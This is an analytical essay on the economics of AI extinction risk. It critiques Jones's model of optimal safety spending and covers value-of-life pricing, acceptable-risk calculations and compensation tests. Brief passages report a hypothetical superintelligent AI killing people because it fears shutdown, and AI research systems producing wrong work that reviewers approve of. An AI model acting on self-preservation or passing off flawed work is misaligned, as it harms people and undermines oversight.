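The first term is the value of removing all the removable risk, 0.5% × 122, or about 60% of GDP. The second term accounts for the limited effectiveness of the spending and is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. Subtracting the second from the first gives about 40% of GDP.

The exact solution is much lower. It comes from the equation

e^(6.93s) = 4.23·(1 − s)²,

where 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122, and the answer is 15.8% of GDP a year. The approximation fails because it is accurate only for small amounts of spending, for two reasons. Returns to safety spending diminish faster than it assumes: by the time spending reaches 40% of GDP, another dollar does one-sixteenth as much as the first dollar did, and the approximation has it doing a third as much. Correcting that alone gives about 21%. The approximation also ignores the fact that people become poorer as they pay. Giving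 up 15.8% of consumption makes each remaining dollar about 41% more valuable, and allowing for this brings the answer down from 21% to 15.8%. The spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

### What the baseline spending buys

That answer is inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life it starts from. Paying 15.8% of consumption a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 a person. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life, and less after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting. Even removing the whole 0.5% risk would be worth only $50,000, so someone who valued their life at $10 million would not pay $88,000 for the smaller reduction.

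The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. When Jones works out how much safety the money buys, he counts ten years of payments. When he works out what the payments cost, he compares them with a value of life expressed in years of consumption, which is right for a single year's payment. In a ten-year period the agent gives up ten times as much. Against a decade's consumption, a life is worth 12 units instead of 122, and the equation becomes

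e^(6.93s) = 0.423·(1 − s)².

No positive share satisfies this equation. At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423, and the gap widens as s rises. The first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending is zero with Jones's baseline inputs. The same correction lowers the simpler formula's result from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year.

With the units corrected, the best level of spending on AI safety changes quickly with the model's inputs, so the correction does not show that safety is a bad investment. If the other baseline values stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. The best amount is 1% of GDP a year at a risk of 2.6%, and about 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians. But the correction undercuts the claim that even a 1% risk justifies large spending on purely selfish grounds. For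 a 1% risk to justify it, safety spending would have to be more effective than Jones's baseline assumes.

### Other inputs

Jones also changes the inputs one at a time. The table gives his published results.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
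| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

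The best share of national income to spend can fall when the money becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, so the amount at stake triples. With ten years of payments counted at full cost, this is the only row in which spending remains worthwhile, at about 2.7% of GDP a year. The best amount is zero in every row that counts only people alive today, though the case with 80% effectiveness falls less than 2% short of the point where spending becomes worthwhile.

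Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0 to 0.99, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the risk arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% in 65.1%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk go as high as 10% raised it to 20.7%. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh gave Jones's baseline as above 8%, but that figure is the average across the simulations.

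These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, and nobody has evidence that an effectiveness of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.1. A result of 65.1% therefore does not mean that spending 1% of GDP has a 65% chance of being right. Correcting the units also reduces the share of simulations in which some spending is worthwhile, from 67% in the published results to about 15%.

### When the best amount is zero

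The agent should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it brings, that is, if

u′(y) > −δ′(0)·β·V.

With Jones's risk curve, this becomes

α × φ·δ₀·βV/u′(y) < 1,

or approximately ξT × WTP < 1, where WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones's agent spends. Making the money five times less effective would bring it below 1, and so would cutting the removable fraction to a fifth or the initial risk to 0.1%. With the units corrected, T drops out of the condition and the exact value for the baseline is 0.42.

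Only 1.8% of Jones's simulations gave a positive share below 1% of GDP. Once the first dollar is worth spending, a slightly higher risk justifies very large sums. In the published version of the baseline, the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24%, and 1% of GDP if it is 0.26%. The jump is this steep because, on the curve Jones chose, the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion.

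The condition multiplies the value of life by the risk, the removable fraction and the effectiveness of the money. The value of life is the best known of the four, and reasonable analysts differ over it by a factor of about two. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT differed almost fortyfold on the risk of AI extinction by 2050. Even Jones's published version gives a share of zero at the superforecasters' 0.03%. Jones has only ranges, not estimates, for the removable fraction and the effectiveness.

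### What does the money buy?

Current spending is tiny compared with any of these figures. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of spending on AI catastrophe risk was under $100 million, over 3,000 times less. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, makes the same comparison (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). *The Economics of p(doom)*, a summary of a paper by the economists Growiec and Prettner, puts current spending at "close to zero dollars". These totals depend on what counts as safety work, since some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

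Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will reach 1.8% of American GDP this year. Jones's 1% would be added to that, and is more than half as large. At $1 million per researcher, that 1% would pay for 310,000 people, far more than now work on the problem. Many of them would first need years of training.

The effect of a large spending increase depends on the shape of the risk curve. Suppose spending rose from $100 million to $55 billion a year, about 0.18% of GDP, and stayed there for ten years. At $10 million per life, the extra spending would need to cut Americans' risk of death by about 0.017 percentage points to pay for itself. If the elasticity were 0.01 at every level of spending, as in Jones's simple formula, a 1% risk would fall by about 0.06 percentage points, and the money would be well spent. On his baseline curve, the risk would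 fall by only about 0.006 percentage points, and most of the money would be wasted. Jones presents the simple formula as a rough guide to the baseline curve, but at this level of spending their results differ tenfold.

The difference comes from how much the early dollars reduce the risk. With a constant elasticity, going from $100 million to $200 million reduces the risk by the same proportion as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. On the baseline curve, the first $100 million does almost nothing. A field that has barely started is probably closer to the constant-elasticity case. That favors spending billions, but it supports spending hundreds of billions much less strongly.

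A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and added that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Some of the spending could increase risk if safety research also makes AI more capable, or gives companies the confidence to release dangerous systems. Jones's model cannot represent that possibility, because the risk δ(x) always falls as spending rises.

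The money could also pay for AI systems to do the research, which would get around the shortage of people. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in a paper summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 459*, expect mistakes in automated safety research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, even if it is wrong. Their errors look strange to human reviewers, and some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow. Their results are also more likely to share the same flaw, so a thousand automated studies may provide much less assurance than a thousand independent ones. Spending a hundred times as much on such work could produce a hundred times as many papers but reduce the risk only slightly.

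The researchers also propose ways to measure the problem. One is to cut off a finished research project at an arbitrary point and see how well an AI agent can continue it. In another, a red team uses an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and a blue team tries to find them with an agent's help. Tests like these could show whether automated research is reliable. To estimate Jones's ξ, we would also need to estimate how much reliable research lowers the chance of extinction.

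The most effective measures might not cost much money. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a new institute, founded by his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will work on the mathematics of AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Gowers argues that the mathematics is still worth doing if it cuts the risk by 0.1%, since that would save over eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but he offers no evidence that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much.

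### Who would pay, and for what?

Jones's agent pays for safety and receives all of the benefit. A real country or company that paid for safety would receive only part of it, and Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that Jones never says who would do the spending. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each reasons that the others will race ahead whatever it does, and that it might be safer than they are, so it races too. He suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. The tax would not by itself stop the race, and the race may determine how far spending can reduce the risk.

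The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that there is any safety measure to spend the money on. He argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the cost of safety is the economic growth that people give up. Jones leaves that cost out of this paper, although an earlier paper of his weighs the growth AI could bring against its risks.

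Gans then argues that AI's value is a reason for optimism. In the scenario he considers, a superintelligent AI kills everyone because it fears that people will shut it down. People have no reason to threaten something so useful, he says, so it has no reason to kill them. This argument addresses only one version of the danger, while Jones's paper also considers people using AI to design a lethal virus and a superintelligence that harms people for reasons other than fear. Even in Gans's scenario, the value of AI in general does not protect any particular system, since companies routinely replace a valuable model with a better one. Gans does take malicious human use seriously and thinks it deserves more attention.

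Another economist, Justin Wolfers, is more sympathetic. Wolfers (2026), *Behind Every Number is a Person*, recaps his September newsletter, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which compares AI safety to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at $10 million each. Wolfers then cites Jones's 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, as a conservative figure for AI safety.

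The comparison explains why people buy protection they will probably never need. But the case for airbags depends on the 5,000 lives they save, and there is no such number for AI safety. To break even, $300 billion would have to save 30,000 American lives in expectation each year, which requires cutting everyone's annual risk of death by about 1 in 11,000. Over ten years, that is 0.09 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of Jones's 1% risk.

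Airbags also leave a car's performance unchanged. In a follow-up newsletter, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) was asked whether AI safety could do the same for AI. He accepts that guardrails could cost investors a great deal, but says Americans should become more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while AI's benefits and dangers run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

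At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, and the lives of everyone alive are worth about $82 quadrillion. The total would reach quintillions only if it included future generations or used a much higher value per life. The benefit of reducing extinction risk is the total multiplied by the reduction in risk. An AI slowdown that cost Americans $3 trillion would therefore be worth it to them if it lowered their risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, but not if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points.

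## How much extinction risk would the same values accept for AI's benefits?

AI could make people much richer and might help them live longer, and slowing it down would delay those gains. How large a chance of extinction people should accept to get them is a separate question from how much to spend on safety. Before he wrote about safety spending, Charles Jones derived an answer from the value of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which a journal published a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

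Some of the risks the paper finds acceptable are one in three or higher. The VSL works well for the change of 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley priced, but not for risks hundreds of times larger.

### Why a price for small risks fails for large ones

If a person's yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, their relative risk aversion is 2. At today's consumption, a year of life gives a utility of 6, compared with zero for death, and the marginal utility of consumption is 1. A year of life is therefore worth six years' consumption. Jones's figures for the US give a similar ratio, with a year of life valued at $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000 per person.

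Now suppose the person faces a probability p of dying at once, and will live as before if they survive. The most they would pay to remove the risk leaves them with consumption c such that

7 − 1/c = (1 − p) × 6.

If they are to accept the same risk instead, they need a consumption level c such that

(1 − p) × (7 − 1/c) = 6.

The table gives both answers as a share of today's consumption, paid or received every year forever. The second column shows the share that the VSL implies, which is six times the risk.

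| Risk of death | Price at the VSL | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

At a 0.1% risk the three figures agree, and at 1% they are still close. At 10%, the person would give up 37.5% of their consumption to avoid the risk but would want their consumption to triple before accepting it. These amounts differ because a dollar matters less to the person the more they consume.

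Utility can never exceed 7, however rich the person becomes. A gamble with a risk of p is therefore worth at most 7 × (1 − p). This falls below 6 once p passes 1 in 7, so no amount of consumption makes up for a risk larger than that.

A government that used the VSL for large risks would accept some risks it should reject and pay too much to remove others. Suppose an AI system would raise everyone's consumption by 80% but carried a 10% risk of killing everyone. At the VSL, the risk costs 60% of consumption, so the government would approve the system, even though each person's expected utility would fall from 6 to 5.8. If the 10% risk already existed, the same government would pay half of everyone's consumption to remove it, which would also leave each person worse off.

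Martin and Pindyck (2019) ran into this problem when they studied pandemics in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They call the VSL a "local measure", meaning that it applies to small changes in risk. Summed over the US population, it comes to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Americans could not pay that much to save their own lives, so the sum overstates what they would give up to avoid a catastrophe that kills a large share of them. Martin and Pindyck also expect a person to pay far more than the VSL to escape certain death, but people could not pay that with their own money, because the paper puts the VSL at about seven times lifetime consumption.

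They solve this by translating deaths into an equally bad loss of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, a catastrophe that kills a random 5% of people is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% cut. The formula is the same as for the third column of the table, but with a 7 in place of the 6. The equivalent cut can never exceed what people have, and would be 87.5% if the catastrophe killed everyone.

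Martin and Pindyck find that society should permanently give up around 10% of consumption to end the threat of pandemics like the 1918 influenza, if they arrive once every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of the population. If such pandemics came twice as often, the figure would be 18%. Both figures assume a risk aversion of 3, and they fall by about half if the VSL is three times lifetime consumption.

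The amounts society would pay to end different dangers also can't simply be added together. In the milder scenario, it would pay about 10% of consumption to end pandemics and 23% to end severe economic slumps, but less than 31% to end both, because each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to bear. But the risk of slumps also accounts for about 40% of the amount for pandemics, since people who may become poor have more reason to avoid a further loss. Pricing AI risk on its own leaves out both effects.

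### How long should a society run a dangerous AI?

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth and might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant forever. After T years of use, survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Society picks T to maximize

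e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI slightly longer makes survivors richer, which adds g × c × u′(c) to their utility. It also adds to the risk, which costs δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and, like the VSL, rises as people get richer. The rule is to run the AI until this value equals growth divided by risk.

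Jones assumes 10% growth, about five times the normal American rate. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the value of a year of life has to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

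With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's level, so reaching 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher.

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is worth more than that from the start, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever its risk aversion. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 1.67% (10% divided by 6) in every row of the table, because every row starts from the same value of life. With log utility, a small change in the assumed yearly risk therefore reduces the best choice from a one-in-three chance of extinction to none. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

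The one-in-three figure is the risk society chooses when it can stop at any time, but it would tolerate a higher one. With log utility, a 19-fold rise in consumption would compensate for a 33% risk, and people in the model get a 55-fold rise. Because log utility has no ceiling, a large enough rise in consumption would compensate for any risk short of certain death. For a 10% risk, consumption would have to roughly double, and for a 50% risk it would have to rise about 400-fold.

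The model also exaggerates the gains from AI because it assumes no growth without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% AI growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With a risk aversion of 2 and a discount rate of 2% to 4%, society no longer uses the AI at all. Adding ordinary growth matters less when AI makes growth much faster than 10%, because 2% is then small by comparison.

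### Which risk aversion is right?

Most of the disagreement in this literature stems from different assumptions about whether utility has a ceiling, and the evidence is mixed. Martin and Pindyck report that research in finance and macroeconomics puts risk aversion between 2 and 5, which favors accepting less extinction risk.

Research on the VSL suggests a lower risk aversion. In these models, the income elasticity of the VSL at today's consumption equals risk aversion plus one-sixth. With a risk aversion of 2, someone with 10% more income would have a VSL about 22% higher. Viscusi's range for American workers was 5% to somewhat more than 10%. Log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, implies about 12%, much closer to that range. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge the conflict and keep the higher risk aversion.

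The AI gamble depends on how much better life would be with 50 times today's consumption, and neither kind of evidence settles this because no study has observed it. Wage studies compare workers whose incomes differ by a modest factor, and financial studies cover gains and losses of ordinary size. If a few times the current American level of consumption provides most of the wellbeing that money can buy, utility has something like a ceiling, and the cautious results hold even if log utility describes today's workers well.

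### A single gamble with faster growth or longer life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly choice with one decision. Society either adopts AI and faces an immediate probability of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. People also discount the future by 1% a year. Combined with the chance of dying, this makes a year's utility count for 2% less with each year that passes.

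With a risk aversion of 2, the total discounted utility of life without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The 350 is what people would get if utility were at its ceiling of 7 from the start. The 25 is the total shortfall from starting below that ceiling, and the gap shrinks over time as ordinary growth makes people richer. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total shortfall drops to 1/0.12, or 8.3, and total utility rises from 325 to 341.7. Society should accept the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

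Even unlimited consumption would only remove the rest of the shortfall, raising the total to 350. The largest acceptable risk is then 7.1%, because ordinary growth would take people 93% of the way to the ceiling without that risk.

Longer life changes the answer much more. Suppose AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The total is now

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458,

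and the largest acceptable risk jumps to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra years. If AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth, society should still accept a risk of up to 26%.

Extra money adds less and less to people's wellbeing, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. Jones says mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change the number of years people can expect to live. Cutting the combined rate of death and discounting from 2% to 1.5% makes a person's expected future a third longer. They would break even if they accepted a 25% risk of extinction in exchange.

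The result therefore depends much more on a medical forecast than on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 3, the largest acceptable risk is 1.9% for fast growth alone and 26.5% if AI also halves mortality. Nobody knows whether AI will double life expectancy, but the calculation counts the full gain as soon as society adopts AI. It also assumes that medicine would otherwise make no progress. Both assumptions raise the acceptable risk.

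### Which people count?

The welfare function in the second model adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born in the future. Births enlarge the population, which offsets some of the discounting. If ρ is the rate at which society discounts future utility, b the birth rate and m the death rate, the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m.

Only the difference between ρ and b matters, and Jones sets it at 1%. That could mean that society discounts at 2% and the birth rate is 1%, or that there are no births and people discount their own futures at 1%. In the second reading, the sum covers only people alive today, each weighted by the chance of still being alive, and every result above is the same. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the discount rates separately for the two cases. For a selfish individual, the chance of dying alone and the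 chance of dying with everyone else add up. For a family line that counts its descendants, births offset the risk of individual deaths but not the risk of everyone dying together.

People alive today have far fewer than 100 years left on average, so the example does not fit them perfectly. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, the largest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 5.6% if AI brings only fast growth, and from 29% to 40% if it also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk is higher because people with less time left have less to lose from an immediate catastrophe and more to gain from better medicine.

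Jones reports one result that does depend on future births. When he sets the birth rate 0.45 percentage points above the discount rate, halving mortality justifies an extinction risk of more than 90%, even with a risk aversion of 3, because the population grows for so long that a lower death rate adds an enormous number of future lives. For people alive today who do not discount their futures, the figure is about 52%.

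### Why do Growiec and Prettner accept so little?

*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at a far stricter limit. In its main case, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A planner acting for humanity accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage prints this as 0.0028%, which is the right probability with a percent sign added by mistake.)

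This is surprising, because lower risk aversion and much faster growth should make the planner accept a higher risk than the 4.9% that Jones's society accepts. The higher discount rate explains little of the gap.

The main cause is the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. With a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = 2 × (1 − 1/√C),

which is zero at C = 1. They describe that level as the minimum a person needs to survive. But the results in their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times higher. Americans consume roughly $40,000 to $56,000 each a year, so the minimum would be about a dollar a year.

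From that starting point, utility is almost at its ceiling, so people would gain very little from growth compared with what they would lose from extinction. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones's paper. No evidence on what people pay for safety supports a value that high. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption and nothing else changes, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 16%.

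The same problem explains why the limit falls to 0.001% when they raise risk aversion to 2. The problem hardly affects their results for log utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. In that case the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%, fairly close to the 35% that Jones gets with nearly logarithmic utility and slower growth.

Jones's function has the opposite weakness. With a risk aversion of 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and clearly prefer being alive. Unless risk aversion is close to 1, a function of this kind cannot both match the American VSL and assign those lives positive utility. Both the strict limit and the looser one depend on a part of the curve that the calculation was not designed to describe.

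Growiec and Prettner assume that AI does not affect how long people live, though they note that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive. If their 3% discount rate consisted of a 2% yearly chance of dying and 1% impatience, and AI halved the chance of dying, the largest acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 34%, even with their own utility function.

They also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if society were going to build the AI anyway. They use log utility for this, which they consider the cautious choice. In all the cases they consider, the planner would give up at least 12% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%, about 19 points of it for the immediate risk alone.

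That is over three times the 5.7% in the table at the start of this section. The payment comes out of consumption that is growing by 30% a year, and people with that growth ahead of them have more to lose. The result shows how much a rich society should pay to protect its prospects but is a poor guide to what people could afford before the growth arrives.

### Should people alive today want to wait?

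Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to AI risk, counts years of life rather than money. His 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will eventually die.

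In his simplest comparison, people have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building AI would then increase average remaining life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is a much more extreme version of Jones's result about mortality, and the 97% limit is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If people discount future years at 1%, the limit falls to about 69%. If AI only doubles the 40 years, the limit is 50% even without discounting. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born, so the 97% doesn't include what they would lose from extinction.

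A more basic objection is that this compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when society could also build it later. Bostrom's fuller models include the option of delay, which gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. He concludes that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

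About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would give survivors very long lives, a rough calculation suggests that a year's delay improves the average person's prospects when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A reduction that large is easy to believe when the risk is 20% and safety research is making progress. If the risk is already 1%, a year's delay would have to remove most of it. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling. A limit of 97% could mislead a reader who took it as a reason to hurry.

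The Effective Altruism Forum post addresses a similar question in terms of money instead of years. It considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. With higher risk aversion, society uses the AI for such a short time that making it slightly safer saves few lives, so the cost of the delay exceeds its benefit.

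### The one-in-three figure in the news

Jones joined Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in the summer of 2026, and his three-year-old paper drew new attention. In a June social media post, Miotti (2026) described him as an economist about to join the company and quoted his sentence that with log utility it is "optimal" to take a one-in-three chance of ending human existence. Miotti did not mention the paper's results for higher risk aversion.

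On July 1 the Ukrainian outlet Focus published a story by Коваленко (2026), *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*, under a headline that calls a 33% probability of human extinction "acceptable" and reports that the biggest company in the AI market has hired an expert. The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru also covered the story, in *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ*, and reported that a Financial Times article about Jones's research drew public attention to him.

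The sentence is in the paper, but on its own it misrepresents the paper's conclusion. It describes one row of a table, which assumes log utility and a hypothetical yearly risk of 1%. The total extinction risk worth accepting falls to zero if that yearly risk doubles, and to 4% if risk aversion rises from 1 to 2. Jones uses the result to show how sensitive the answer is to such assumptions. He finds the most extreme version unappealing, in which log utility implies that almost any risk is worth taking for unlimited consumption. He also told Gilson that he has argued for spending at least 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk.

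Still, the coverage raises a fair concern, because someone who studies how much extinction risk is worth accepting now works for a company that could profit from accepting it. The working paper came out in November 2023, which counts against any suggestion that Anthropic influenced the research. Jones also disclosed his move to Anthropic in his article for the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to the author's note in the Chinese translation, Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proofs. He has been on leave from Stanford and a paid employee of the company since June 30.

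The article is mostly about growth. Jones calls AI a double-edged sword and names cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons as possible sources of catastrophe. He considers these dangers more speculative than AI's effects on jobs and inequality, but says they should be taken seriously.

He now stresses that tasks machines can't yet do will hold the economy back, perhaps for decades. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5% a year, and he still treats 10% as possible in some scenarios. At 5% growth, the rule from his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a much lower limit. Growth divided by a 1% yearly risk is 5, which is less than the current value of a year of life, so even a society with log utility should leave the AI switched off. It should switch the AI on only if the yearly risk is below about 0.83%.

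## What does a sum of willingness to pay show?

When Shulman and Thornley multiply one value per life by the whole population, they are in effect adding up what 330 million people would pay for the same small cut in risk. The usual defense of that step is the Kaldor–Hicks test, from two 1939 papers by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so.

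### Why economists wanted the test

Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 helped bread buyers but hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone it affected as in some sense equal. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no grounds for that assumption because they could not compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

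Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, sided with Robbins. He compared people's preferences to many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who wants a single temperature has to choose a weight for each reading, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

Kaldor's test seemed to avoid the problem. He says an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). He considered whether the landlords should actually get the money a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks agreed that payment was a matter of distribution.

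Kaldor claimed that any change that passes the test is an improvement, and Hicks endorsed the claim with some hesitation. The philosopher John Broome points out in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024) that neither gave an argument for it. In *Kaldor on Welfare*, Graaff (1989) interprets the test more modestly, as a test of economic efficiency. On that reading, a policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, which leaves open whether anyone should adopt it.

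### Three people and one shared risk

A lower risk of extinction is a shared good, so nobody can buy more of it than their neighbor. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives the standard rule for valuing such goods, which is to add up what all the affected people would pay for them.

Suppose a safety program costs $900 and lowers by 1 in 10,000 the risk that three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, all die. Each pays $300 in tax.

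| Person | VSL | What the cut is worth | Tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 million | $1,000 | $300 | +$700 |
| Ben | $5 million | $500 | $300 | +$200 |
| Cal | $1 million | $100 | $300 | −$200 |

The cut is worth $1,600 in total, so the program passes. Ann could give Cal the $200 he loses and still be $500 ahead. If she doesn't, Cal has paid $300 for something worth $100 to him.

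A reverse version of the test, which Glick and Lozada (2021) call the Hicks test in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, rejects a policy if the losers could pay the gainers to give it up. Cal would pay at most $200 to stop the program, and Ann and Ben would want $900 to give it up, so the program passes this version too.

A government could build the compensation into the tax by charging each person about 56% of what the cut is worth to them. Ann would pay $562.50, Ben $281.25 and Cal $56.25, and all three would gain. But the government would have to know how much each person is willing to pay, and people who expect a bill have a reason to understate it.

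Agencies instead use one average VSL. Here the average is $5.33 million, which prices the cut in risk at $533 per person and gives the same total of $1,600. Broome notes that a uniform value departs from the Kaldor–Hicks test, because poorer people would pay less than the average. When everyone gets the same cut in risk, using the average doesn't change the total, but it hides Cal's loss.

Cal's VSL may be low because he is poor or because he doesn't much mind danger. The sum treats the two cases alike unless an analyst weights each dollar by the payer's income. If part of Ann's $1,000 is for Ben's safety, which Ben's own $500 already covers, the sum may also count that safety twice.

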